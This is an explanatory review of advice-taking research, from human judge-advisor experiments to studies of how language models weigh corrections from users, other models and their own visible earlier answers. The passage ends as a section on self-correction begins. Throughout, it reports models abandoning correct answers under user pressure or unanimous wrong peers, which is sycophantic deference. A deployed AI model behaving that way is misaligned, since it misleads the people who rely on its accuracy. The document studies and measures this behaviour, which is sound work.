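# How Language Models Weigh Advice from Humans and from Other AI Systems

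## The study of advice-taking, from people to language models

Research on advice-taking examines how people respond to someone else's opinion when they already have their own. Psychologists usually ask questions with numerical answers, which make it easy to measure how far a person's opinion moves. Researchers have begun to run the same experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model often encounters disagreement after it has an answer, when a user objects, a second model proposes something else, or the model reviews its own work and reaches a different answer. How much the model changes its answer can depend on who disagrees, even when the content of the disagreement is the same.

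That dependence matters because developers build systems in which several models check one another's work, and people count on being able to correct a model that has gone wrong. A model that gives a source too little or too much weight can reject good corrections or accept bad ones.

### The judge-advisor design

The standard experiment goes back to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). A participant in the role of judge makes an estimate alone, sees an estimate from an advisor, and then gives a final one. The judge can keep the first estimate, adopt the advisor's, or choose something in between.

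*Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) is a recent example, in which 197 students estimated airline distances between European capitals. Each student gave a first estimate in kilometres and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7. Two of the three groups then saw the estimate of someone who had done the task earlier, and gave a final estimate. The third group, the control, also gave a second estimate but got no advice. People may revise an answer simply because someone tells them to think again, and without the control group an experimenter would attribute that change to the advisor.

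Researchers usually measure advice-taking by the weight of advice, which is how far the judge moves from the first estimate toward the advice, divided by the distance between the two. Suppose a judge estimates that London is 1,000 km from Rome, is advised that it is 1,400 km, and settles on 1,120 km. The judge has moved 120 of the 400 km toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.3.

Whether 0.3 is too low depends on how accurate the two estimates are. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, calculate the best weight for estimates that scatter around the truth independently of each other. If judge and advisor are equally accurate, the judge should average the two estimates, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. Otherwise, the best weight depends on their error variances (the average squared error): a judge with three times the advisor's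 error variance should put 75% of the weight on the advice. Averaging can help even when the advisor is much less accurate than the judge. The average of two independent estimates has a quarter of their summed variance, so it is more accurate on average than the judge's own estimate as long as the advisor's error variance is less than three times the judge's.

### How far people move

People mostly move less than halfway from their first estimate toward the advice. Across 53 articles with 17,296 participants, the pooled weight of advice is 0.39, and tests for publication bias suggest that the true figure may be somewhat lower. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting, which means giving advice less weight than its accuracy warrants and favouring one's own first estimate. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but usually not the reasons for the advisor's,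 and another is that they are overconfident.

Groups that behave quite differently can have the same average, so an average near 0.4 does not mean that the typical person moves 40% of the way. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, reanalysed more than 100,000 judgments from 49 experiments and sorted them by whether the person ignored the advice, adopted it or compromised. Compromise was the most common response and full adoption was fairly rare, but the mix varied a lot between experiments and between people. In some experiments, more judges ignored the advice than compromised.

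People give more weight to advice when they are told the advisor is good. In the same pool of 53 articles, the weight is 0.48 for advisors whom the experimenter presents as good (experts, for instance), 0.37 for those described neutrally and 0.32 for those presented as poor. Even 0.48 seems low, since a judge who believes the advisor is the better estimator should move more than halfway toward the advice. The weight also depends on the kind of question. With no useful information about the advisor, people move about 35% of the way on questions with one correct answer and 55% on matters of opinion or uncertain forecasts. Among adults, the judge's age, gender and culture made no detectable difference.

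### Advice from algorithms

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists studied whether people treat a formula's advice differently from a person's. The two best-known findings appear to contradict each other.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to play admissions officer and predict how well real business students had done. Participants could tie a cash bonus either to their own forecasts or to those of a statistical model. Before choosing, some had seen the model's results over 15 practice cases, some had seen their own, some both and some neither. The model was far more accurate, with forecasts that correlated 0.53 with the real outcomes, against 0.16 for the human forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Participants who saw both sets of results were among the least likely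 to choose the model, although 83% of them, across the five studies, had seen it outperform the human. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing a human make larger mistakes did not consistently lower confidence in the human. The same pattern appeared when participants chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts instead of their own.

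Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used the judge-advisor design instead of a bet. Participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" (he weighed 164) and guessed again. Half were told that the advice came from an algorithm and half that it came from earlier participants. The weight of advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. The corresponding weights were 0.37 and 0.21 for song rankings, and 0.38 and 0.26 for predictions of romantic attraction. Asked to predict the attraction result, 119 researchers on average wrongly expected the human label to produce the higher weight.

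Timing explains much of the contradiction. Logg and colleagues measured trust before anyone had seen the algorithm fail. In the 2015 experiments, people who had not yet seen any results either preferred the model or were indifferent, and aversion set in after they saw it make errors. Trust also depends on whose estimate the algorithm is compared with. In a further experiment by Logg and colleagues, 88% of participants preferred an algorithm's estimate to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own, so some apparent distrust of machines is a preference for one's own judgment.

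"Appreciation" is relative here, since people can give an algorithm more weight than a person and still give it too little. In a follow-up, one group received the estimate of a single person picked from a pool of 314, and another group received an algorithm's estimate based on all 314. By the averaging argument, the right weight was about 0.5 for the single person and nearly 1 for the algorithm. Participants gave them 0.24 and 0.34, so the algorithm had more influence but fell much further short of the right weight. A gap between two labels therefore cannot show by itself which source people are misjudging, because that depends on how much weight each source should get.

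Later work suggests that whether people favor AI or a human also depends on the task. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a meta-analysis in which Jackson Lu and seven co-authors pooled 163 earlier comparisons to reconcile the two findings. People preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than a human and saw no need for a personal touch. Otherwise, they leaned toward the human.

The newest experiments use chatbots, and they complicate what counts as a preference for an advisor. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. They assigned each participant to discuss the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, another person or nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisors, by roughly 0.9 standard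 deviations. Donations hardly differed, averaging £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance. A likely reason is that the chatbot and the human advisors named nearly the same sum when they named one at all. Rating an advisor highly is different from moving toward its advice, and an experiment that recorded only the ratings would have missed that donations were so similar.

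Even ranking sources by how far people move toward their advice can be hard. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) ran a forecasting game with 69 participants and labelled advice as coming from a company's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. Fitting one weight per source to everyone's forecasts together gave 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55, respectively. Averaging within each person first gave 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44, which ranks the human expert highest. The pooled method gives more weight to rounds with a large gap between forecast and advice. With so few people and overlapping margins of error, neither ranking deserves much confidence.

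### When the judge is a language model

The three steps are almost the same for a language model, which answers, receives advice and answers again. How much the experimenter controls is different, because of the form in which a model receives a conversation.

A language model's prompt is everything it receives before it writes. In a chat, the prompt contains the whole conversation so far, divided by markers into roles. The system role contains instructions from whoever set up the application, the user role contains what the person typed, and the assistant role contains the model's earlier replies. Many applications add a role for the output of tools such as a search engine. The model normally retains nothing between conversations, and products that offer "memory" generally do so by putting saved text back into the prompt.

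A language model has access to its first answer only if that answer is still in the prompt. An experimenter can delete the answer and present the advice as if the question were new, or insert an answer the model never gave. These changes let the experimenter distinguish the model's tendency to stick with its own answer from ordinary disagreement with the advice. The distinction is difficult to draw with people, because a student who has just estimated the distance from London to Rome at 1,000 km cannot erase that estimate from memory.

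The experimenter can also ask the same model the same question a thousand times, with a different advisor each time, without any trial affecting the next. People learn from earlier trials, which makes it harder to compare advisors. Schultze and colleagues found that good advice on one distance improved students' unaided first estimates of later ones. Experiments on models still need a control condition, because models usually pick their words with some randomness and may change their answers when asked again without advice.

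In experiments on language models, the advisor is often just a sentence in the prompt, such as "An expert in this field answered 1,400", with no expert behind it. The experimenter can replace "an expert" with "another AI model" and change nothing else. This is a very pure form of the method used in the photograph experiment, and it isolates the effect of the label well. It is a weaker guide to what happens when a real person or a real second model argues back, with its own wording and its own mistakes. It also adds a complication that human experiments lack, because a sentence about another model's answer usually arrives in the user role, so the person typing is in some sense vouching for it.

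The averaging benchmark assumes that judge and advisor err independently. Two copies of one model, or two models with similar training data, may well make the same mistakes. When they do, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than agreement between two strangers would be.

Two further features of language models affect what an experimenter can observe. The first is that a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The log-probability is the logarithm of that number: 0 for certainty, about −0.69 for a 50% chance, about −4.6 for 1%. When the provider makes these values available, they can show that advice had an effect even if the answer stayed the same. For example, if an objection lowers a model's probability for option A from 90% to 60%, the model will usually still answer A. The second feature is the step-by-step reasoning that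 many current models write before answering. This text can discuss the advice explicitly, although the reasons it gives may not be what changed the answer. Reasoning can also confound a comparison. If the model reasons at length only the second time it is asked, the extra reasoning may account for a change that looks like deference to the advisor.

A correction to a model's answer can come from a human, typically the user in the conversation, or from another model acting as a reviewer or debate partner. It can also come from the model itself, when a developer has it check its earlier answer or shows it an answer from a separate run. The same words, such as "the answer should be 1,400", can come from any of these three sources, which makes it possible to compare the sources.

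### Changing one's mind and doing as one is told

Suppose a taxi driver believes the ring road is the quickest way to the station. A passenger who has just come that way says two lanes are closed, so the driver decides the bridge is quicker and takes it. On another day, a passenger asks for the bridge, and the driver takes it while still thinking the ring road would be faster. Someone watching from the pavement would see no difference between the two trips.

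In the lane-closure case, the driver's judgment changes because someone else disagrees. This is evidential deference, and the right amount depends on how likely the other person is to be correct. Following the request is compliance, which means doing what one is told whether or not one's judgment has changed. The right amount of compliance depends on who is entitled to decide, and the passenger has some claim to decide because they are paying and may prefer the view.

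Classic advice experiments largely avoid the problem because judges receive a bonus for accuracy and so have little reason to write down a number they think is wrong. A language model has no such bonus, and developers train it to follow users' instructions. If a user says the answer is 1,400 and the model then gives 1,400, researchers cannot tell from the final answer alone whether the model revised its estimate or went along with the user. A model that shifts its answer further for a user than for another AI with an equally good record is making an error if the question is how far London is from Rome, but is responding appropriately if the question is which of two drafts the user wants to send.

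## How the weight given to advice is measured

For estimates on a scale, the usual measure is the weight of advice described in the previous section. As a formula, it is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

With a first estimate of 100, advice of 140 and a final estimate of 112, the weight is 12/40, or 0.3.

### Where the formula fails

If the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. The weight falls below 0 or above 1 when the final estimate lands outside the range between the first estimate and the advice. For example, someone who dates an event to 1970 and is then advised that it was 1975 gets a weight of 1.4 for settling on 1977 and −0.4 for settling on 1968. In *Belief Revision and Delusions*, Kaliuzhna, Chambon and colleagues (2012) put 35 questions about dates to 30 people with schizophrenia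 and 30 without. The advice matched the first estimate in 2.3% of answers, and the final estimate fell outside the range in another 6.3%.

Kaliuzhna and colleagues discarded these cases. For their participant averages, Liu and Sinchaisri changed ratios below 0 to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1, and dropped rounds in which the advice was less than five units from the first forecast. Small gaps exaggerate the effect of random changes because the formula divides by the gap. When the advice is 2 units away, a random change of 1 unit toward it counts as a weight of 0.5. Such changes are common in language models, since many give a slightly different number each time someone asks.

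How far the advice is from the judge's first estimate affects the weight it gets, even when the arithmetic works. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which people gave less weight to advice that was very close to their first estimate or very far from it. When the advice was close, people often kept their first estimate, which counts as a weight of zero, but became more confident in it. A weight of zero can therefore mean that the judge dismissed the advice or took it as confirmation. Because distance affects weight, an experimenter who compares two advisors should keep their advice equally far from the judge's first estimate.

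An average weight also hides the mix of ignoring, adopting and compromising that Helmer and colleagues described. The group without schizophrenia in Kaliuzhna and colleagues' experiment had a mean weight of 0.39, but 53% of their answers ignored the advice, 28% adopted it in full and only 20% fell in between. In *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) replace the average with the probability of declining the advice, the probability of adopting it, and the distance the judge moves when compromising. These separate measures are more informative about the effect of source labels, because the word "expert" might lead judges to adopt some advice they would otherwise have declined, without changing how far they move when they compromise.

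### Choices between options

Most experiments on language models use multiple-choice questions, where there is no halfway point between A and B. The simplest measure is the switch rate, the share of questions on which the final answer differs from the first. It is useful only if it also records whether the model switched to the advisor's answer, since a model that moves from B to C after an advisor recommends A has switched without following the advice.

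When a question has a correct answer, researchers can also record whether the switch helped. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, define the harmful revision rate as the share of initially correct answers that become wrong, and the beneficial revision rate as the share of initially wrong answers that become correct. The two rates have different denominators. If a model starts with 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, a harmful rate of 20% means 18 right answers become wrong, while a beneficial rate of 60% means only 6 wrong answers become right.

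Switch rates also depend heavily on which questions the experimenter picks, and including more borderline cases could produce a very different figure for the same model. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked eleven frontier models for a verdict on each of 240 short moral vignettes 21 times, to measure how settled each model's view was. They then had a user voice a fairly confident opposing opinion. This raised Claude Sonnet 5's switch rate by 25.5 percentage points across all the vignettes, and by 91.7 points on the ten where its own verdicts had been most divided.

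To measure influence that doesn't switch the answer, researchers usually convert the model's probabilities into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). In the earlier example of an objection that lowers a probability from 90% to 60%, the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 0.41, a change of −1.79, and the answer stays the same. A fall from 55% to 45% changes the log-odds by only −0.40, but it flips the answer in a two-option question, so the switch rate counts this smaller change and not the larger one.

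### What a rational judge would do

A model should sometimes move, so none of these numbers shows whether it moved too far. For a choice between two options, the benchmark is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence.

Suppose the judge puts a probability of 0.75 on B, and an advisor who is right 70% of the time says A. If B is correct, the advisor has made a mistake, which happens with probability 0.3. If A is correct, the advisor is right, which happens with probability 0.7. Assuming that the advisor's mistakes are independent of the judge's, the probability that remains on B is:

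(0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 0.225 / 0.4 = 0.5625

The judge should keep B but be much less sure of it. A judge who switches to A has given the advice too much weight, and one who remains 75% sure of B has given it too little, even though keeping B is right. The advice should lower the judge's log-odds for B by 0.85, from 1.10 to 0.25. The main reason for using log-odds is that advice from this advisor should move them by 0.85 wherever the judge starts.

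With two options, the judge should switch only if the advisor's accuracy is higher than the judge's own confidence. For a judge who is 75% confident, the right switch rate is therefore 0% with a 70%-accurate advisor and 100% with an 80%-accurate one.

Many benchmarks offer four options, which makes disagreement more informative to the judge. An advisor that is 70% accurate and errs at random picks each wrong answer only 10% of the time. Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.75 to B and splits the rest evenly among the other three options. If the advisor answers A, the probability of B should fall to 0.50 and that of A should rise from 0.08 to 0.39. The judge should still choose B, though by a smaller margin than its initial confidence might suggest.

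Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, built an experiment around the two-option calculation. They asked models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 12B, to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told them another language model's answer and accuracy. The other model was fictitious, so the researchers could set its accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%. The comparison with Bayes' rule works only if the judge's confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers held at 75% are right about 75% of the time. Gemma's raw probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers first rescaled them using 40,000 questions.

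*BASIL* (2025) applies Bayes' rule without a stated accuracy for the adviser. It prompts a model for its belief in a claim, for how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true or false, and for its belief after seeing the evidence. It then checks whether the final belief follows from the earlier answers. This separates a reasonable change in belief from an excessive one, which a switch rate cannot do. But it only tests whether the model's answers are consistent with each other, so a model that rates users as almost never wrong could agree with every user and still pass.

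For numerical estimates, the benchmark is to weight each source by the inverse of its error variance. With independent errors and one advisor, this gives:

best weight of advice = judge's error variance / (judge's error variance + advisor's error variance)

The 50% and 75% weights in the previous section come from this rule, which also shows how much accuracy is lost when the weight is wrong. If judge and advisor are equally accurate, averaging their estimates cuts the judge's error variance by 50%. A weight of 0.3 still cuts it by 42%, but a weight of 0.1 cuts it by only 18%. Moderate egocentric discounting therefore loses fairly little accuracy. Trying to fine-tune the weights can do more harm. Bednarik and Schultze show that plain averaging beats weights based on the judge's impression when two people differ little in ability or the judge misreads the difference.

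### When unequal weights are justified

A judge can give a human more weight than an AI system without being biased against AI. The human may be more accurate, in which case the formula above gives the human more weight. Even if the two are equally accurate, the human may deserve more weight when the judge is a language model that tends to make the same mistakes as the AI advisor.

Take a judge, an AI peer and a human who are equally accurate, each with an error variance of 1. The errors of the judge and the AI peer correlate at 0.6, and the human's errors are independent of both. By symmetry the two AI estimates should get equal weight, so the judge can average them first. The average of two estimates with correlation r has a variance of (1 + r)/2, which here is 0.8. The judge then combines that average with the human's estimate by inverse variance:

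human's weight = 0.8 / (0.8 + 1) = (1 + 0.6) / (3 + 0.6) = 0.44

The two AI estimates share the remaining 0.56, or 0.28 each. If the correlation were zero, each of the three estimates would get a third. If it were 1, the AI peer's estimate would repeat the judge's, and the human's would get half.

In this example, even a less accurate human deserves at least as much weight as each AI system, until the human's error variance reaches 1.6 times theirs. Using the best weights instead of equal weights only lowers the combined error variance from 0.47 to 0.44. Three fully independent sources would give 0.33, so the shared mistakes add much more error than the wrong weights do.

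This argument applies only when the judge has both advisors' estimates at once. If the judge hears from one advisor at a time, and that advisor is as accurate as the judge, the best weight is 0.5 whether or not their errors are correlated. Many experiments on source labels present one advisor at a time, so correlated errors cannot justify giving two such advisors different weights in those experiments.

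A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for some current models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses to a prompt. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56 on one dataset and 0.60 on another. Whether models came from the same company made no clear difference. On the first dataset, the average correlation was 0.42 for pairs of frontier models from different companies and 0.40 for three Gemini models. The correlation between the errors of frontier models and those of small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) was much lower, at 0.07. Because the models were choosing between two options, these figures are only a rough guide to how errors in numerical estimates would correlate.

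The same reasoning shows how much a group of advisors is worth. The average of n equally accurate estimates whose errors correlate at r has the same variance as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Three advisors whose errors correlate at 0.6 count as 3/2.2, or about 1.4, independent advisors. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their errors correlated at 0.391 on average. The formula gives 9/4.13, or 2.18 independent models. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, where r is the average correlation, so even a thousand models with this correlation would count as fewer than 2.6 independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent voters with the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously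 wrong.

The effective number measures how much independent information a group contains, not how often the group is right. In Hossain and colleagues' first dataset, the three frontier models were equivalent to only 1.4 independent models, yet their majority vote was 93.3% accurate. A mixed group of eleven frontier and open-weight models was equivalent to 3.8 independent models, but its majority vote was less accurate, at 91.5%, because many of its members were weaker.

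### Controls

A model might change its answer on 40% of questions after "a human expert" disagrees. Several factors other than the expert could explain that rate, and experimenters need a separate control for each.

A model that changes its answer after receiving advice might have changed it anyway, so experimenters can run the same conversation without the advice and subtract how often the answer changes there. Huang and Zhang did this in about 760,000 replayed conversations, deleting the user's line of disagreement and keeping everything else identical. Even without the disagreement, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer up to 26% of the time on some of the arithmetic problems. They also found that when a conversation started from an answer the model gave only occasionally, most models drifted back to their usual answer, almost regardless of what the user said. An experimenter who samples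 each first answer only once will mistake some of that drift for deference.

In their no-advice control, Kumaran and colleagues replaced both the model's first answer and the advisor's answer with "xx". Gemma's final confidence in that condition differed from what Bayes' rule predicts by an average of only 0.001. Since asking twice did not by itself distort the model's confidence, the researchers could attribute the distortions in other conditions to the information added there.

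The order in which advice appears can also produce a difference in weight. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) moved an identical claim by an authority from before the question to after it, and agreement with the claim rose in all five models, with the smallest rise 2.6 points. If the human's advice always comes last, an apparent preference for humans may be a preference for whatever came last. The problem is most obvious when a judge sees two advisors together, as in *Human aversion?* (2025), which measures each advisor's weight by how close the final answer is to that advisor's prediction compared with the other's. The experimenter should swap the order on half the trials. For yes/no questions, it also helps to ask both "was this wrong?" and "was this acceptable?", because Huang and Zhang found that pressure moves models toward the word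 "no" as well as toward a different verdict.

The advice should be right as often as it is wrong. Otherwise, a model could score well by always rejecting advice or always accepting it. Qu and colleagues tested both right and wrong advice on four open-weight models and concluded that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. Each model answered a question, saw the answers of six simulated peers and answered again. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the harmful revision rate was 62.9%, which is 47.3 points above its baseline. When all six gave the right answer, the beneficial revision rate was 51.5%, which is 18.8 points above its baseline.

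Much of that contrast, though, comes from the baseline, a split group in which three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Such a group already pushes the model toward the right answer, which leaves more room for wrong peers to do harm than for correct peers to help. Without the baseline, the rates are 62.9% and 51.5%, a much smaller difference. Qu and colleagues point out that some of the remaining difference may reflect difficulty, since the questions a model first gets wrong tend to be harder. One of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B, followed the peers almost every time, abandoning 95.5% of its right answers and correcting 98.2% of its wrong ones.

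### Taking the speaker away

Even with these controls, an experiment can confuse the influence of a speaker with the influence of the words. The line "Person 1: The answer is B" names a speaker and also puts "The answer is B" into the prompt. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (July 2026), Hu and Qu separated the two influences by removing the speaker and keeping the assertion.

The researchers tested six open-weight models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters on 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven datasets. After each model answered a question once, they added six lines that all gave the same option as the answer and asked again. They read the model's probabilities for the options directly to keep randomness out of the comparison. In the main condition, the lines gave whichever wrong option the model had rated most likely, and only their source varied. One version named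 no speaker and repeated "The answer is X" under a heading indicating that the text had appeared before the final answer. The others attributed the lines to numbered people, to named peers who spoke more casually, or to a panel of expert professors. In two further conditions, the added text did not give an answer.

| What the model saw before answering again | Right answers abandoned when the lines were wrong | Wrong answers corrected when the lines were right |
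|---|---|---|
| A request to double-check (no answer asserted) | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Six neutral reminders (no answer asserted) | 19.7% | 9.6% |
| Six assertions, no speaker | 66.5% | 63.1% |
| Six assertions by "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% | 55.5% |
| Six assertions by named peers | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| Six assertions by an expert panel | 79.4% | 78.4% |

When the assertions were wrong, the expert panel raised the harmful revision rate by 69.1 points over the request to double-check. The assertions alone account for 56.2 of those points, and attributing them to the panel added the other 12.9. Attributing them to named peers added almost nothing, and attributing them to numbered people made them less effective. Most of the panel's effect seems to come from the sentence introducing the professors. On questions where the model was not already near-certain, putting "Expert" before each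 line added 1.9 points, and the introduction added another 8.8.

The table also shows that the asymmetry between misleading and correcting models almost disappears when the baseline is neutral. Assertions with no speaker raised harmful revision by 56.2 points and beneficial revision by 55.5, compared with a plain request to double-check. The questions and four of the six models are the same ones that Qu and colleagues used.

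Hu and Qu tested what makes models change their answers. Asserting an option that did not exist, such as E when the choices ended at D, produced a harmful revision rate of only 15.2%, so the models were not reacting to just any text that looked like an answer. Rewording each assertion made almost no difference. In a smaller test with two models, the rate was between 85% and 99% when the assertions were described as coming from a person, a database, an expert or a retrieved reference, and 52% when they were called an unrelated random string. Hu and Qu infer that models treat the assertions as evidence, and that a source matters mainly by making that evidence look better or worse.

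They also suggest that models can mistake repetition for a majority, but their results indicate that the assertion itself matters more than its repetition. In the same two models, a single unattributed line caused a harmful revision rate of 91.6%, and six identical lines caused a rate of 74.7%. With named speakers, the rates were 51.3% for one and 62.7% for six.

Part of the 66.5% may come from the disruption of having strange text in the prompt rather than from persuasion. When the six unattributed lines asserted the correct answer that the model had already given, the model still abandoned it 25.7% of the time, more than twice as often as after a request to double-check. It is also debatable whether the condition has no speaker, because the lines arrive with the request to answer again and a model could reasonably attribute them to whoever is asking.

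This result changes what the figures from earlier conformity studies mean. Qu and colleagues report that unanimous wrong peers led models to abandon 62.9% of their right answers. That figure still fairly measures how often such a prompt corrupts an answer, which matters to anyone building a system from several models. But it does not measure how much the models defer to peers, because the same words with no peers attached might have changed nearly as many answers. Subtracting 66.5 percentage points from the earlier figures would not correct them, because the no-speaker rate ranged from 42% for Gemma-2-9B to 92% for Qwen2.5-7B, and adding numbered people raised it for two models and lowered it for the other four. Hu and Qu recommend that each study report its own rates for a plain repeat, for the assertion with no speaker and for the assertion with a speaker, and the difference between the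 last two.

It is unclear how far this extends to the strongest models. Hu and Qu's models are small and had to pick an option without reasoning first. When the researchers hid the options and let two of the models answer freely, the no-speaker rate was still 75.4%, but the expert panel added only 2.1 points. Claude Opus 5, one of the frontier models Huang and Zhang tested, hardly changed its answers to the moral vignettes when given an opposing opinion or a mild challenge, so a no-speaker rate near 66% is unlikely to hold for every current model.

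Experiments that compare two labels on the same sentence are less exposed to this problem, because the effect of the bare assertion is present under both labels. But they can still understate a label's effect if the model already switches most of its answers without one. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 91.8% of its right answers when the assertion had no named speaker, so even the most persuasive label could add only about 8 points to its switch rate. Probabilities are a more sensitive measure in such cases. Across the six models, attributing the assertion to an expert panel raised harmful revision by about a fifth compared with bare assertions, but it raised the average probability shifted onto the wrong option by about three quarters, from 0.21 to 0.37.

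## How much weight a model gives its own earlier answer

A language model usually receives advice while its own first answer is still in the prompt. It can give too much weight to that answer or to the advisor. In a July 2025 experiment, Kumaran and colleagues measured both errors against Bayes' rule by controlling what the model could see.

### Showing and hiding the first answer

One of the questions was whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. After the model answered, a second prompt repeated the exchange, with the model's answer either shown or replaced by "xx". The prompt then stated that a fictitious advisor, supposedly trained on the same data, agreed or disagreed, or it withheld the advisor's answer. Finally, it gave the model a chance to change its answer. Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions under every combination of these conditions.

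Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the advice opposed the first answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%, respectively. With no advice, Gemma never changed its answer when the first was visible, but did so roughly 12% of the time when it was hidden.

When Gemma received no advice, seeing its earlier answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21. A rational judge's confidence would not have changed, because Gemma had just worked out the answer from the same question, so seeing it added no new information. Kumaran and colleagues call this choice-supportive bias, after people's tendency to think better of an option because they chose it.

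Opposing advice had too much influence as well. With the first answer hidden, it moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while agreeing advice moved it about 1.1 times as far. In the earlier example, the judge's confidence in B should fall by 0.19, from 0.75 to 0.56. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to about 0.27, and the judge would switch to A when it should have kept B.

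The 2.58 is an average and may not hold for a given question, but Gemma's actual switching shows the same problem. A rational judge would keep any answer it was more than 70% sure of when a 70%-accurate advisor disagreed, but Gemma switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was at least 96%. On a two-option question, a 50%-accurate advisor is no better than a coin toss and should change nothing, but Gemma still switched more than half the time when its confidence was below 77%.

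Kumaran and colleagues found both biases in other models too, though not in equal measure:

| Judge | Switch rate under opposing advice, own answer hidden | Switch rate under opposing advice, own answer visible | Effect of opposing advice on confidence, as a multiple of Bayes' rule (answer hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 |
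| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not measurable |

The last cell is empty because OpenAI does not give outsiders o1-preview's probabilities. GPT-4o differed from the other models. Without advice, seeing its own answer cut its switch rate from 35.2% to 0.7%, but when an advisor disagreed, seeing that answer barely reduced switching. A fifth model, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, did not follow the advice at all.

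These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the sizes of the two effects may be quite different in current models. The advisor was an AI system in every condition, so the experiment gives no evidence on whether a human's disagreement would have influenced the models more or less.

### Why a visible answer sticks

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was simply copying the answer in front of it without considering the question again. They gave it a task it always got right, picking the even number out of two, and in some trials replaced its right answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own right answer only 8.8% of the time, so it must have been processing the question as well as the answer. This does not rule out a milder form of copying on harder questions, where the model has less basis for rejecting the answer it sees.

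The bias toward an earlier answer remained even when the prompt also contained the evidence. To test whether text in the prompt outweighs what a model learned in training, the researchers made up 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt. The model switched answers 17.2% of the time when its earlier answer was visible and 33.2% of the time when it was hidden.

The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another language model of similar size and unknown accuracy. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time, compared with 31.3% when it was hidden. Gemma therefore gave extra weight to its own answer but no detectable weight to another model's, which is close to the reverse of what a rational judge would do. Gemma's own answer gives it no new information, while another model's answer probably deserves some weight because that model may have got right what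 Gemma got wrong.

### How a model can be both stubborn and easily swayed

Users often complain that chatbots defend bad answers and also that they give in at the first objection. The latitude results suggest that both complaints can be true of the same model. The model becomes too confident when its own answer is visible to it, and it loses too much confidence when it receives an objection. Which effect is stronger depends on what is in the prompt.

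A model's boost from seeing its own answer can cancel out its overreaction to opposing advice. When Gemma saw its own answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.0 times as far as it should under Bayes' rule, after subtracting the boost. For the judge who starts at 0.75, the boost adds 0.21 and the advice subtracts 0.375. The result is 0.585, very close to the correct 0.5625, and the judge rightly keeps B. This is again only an illustration using average figures, but the measured averages are similar. After opposing advice, Gemma's final confidence was 0.086 too high with its answer visible and 0.30 too low with it hidden.

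Hiding a model's earlier answer to make it less stubborn may therefore make it give in to almost any objection. Developers also can't count on stubbornness and overreaction to objections cancelling out in another model. GPT-4o's confidence was 0.25 too low after opposing advice even when it could see its own answer.

The cause of the oversensitivity is less clear. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may teach models to defer, since people tend to like being agreed with. But a model that defers to everyone should also overreact to advice that agrees with its answer, and Gemma gave such advice nearly the right weight. Running the same experiment on models without that training would help settle the question.

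### The self-correction blind spot

A model that checks its own work without an advisor has to notice any mistake itself. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models are worse at noticing a mistake when it is in their own reply.

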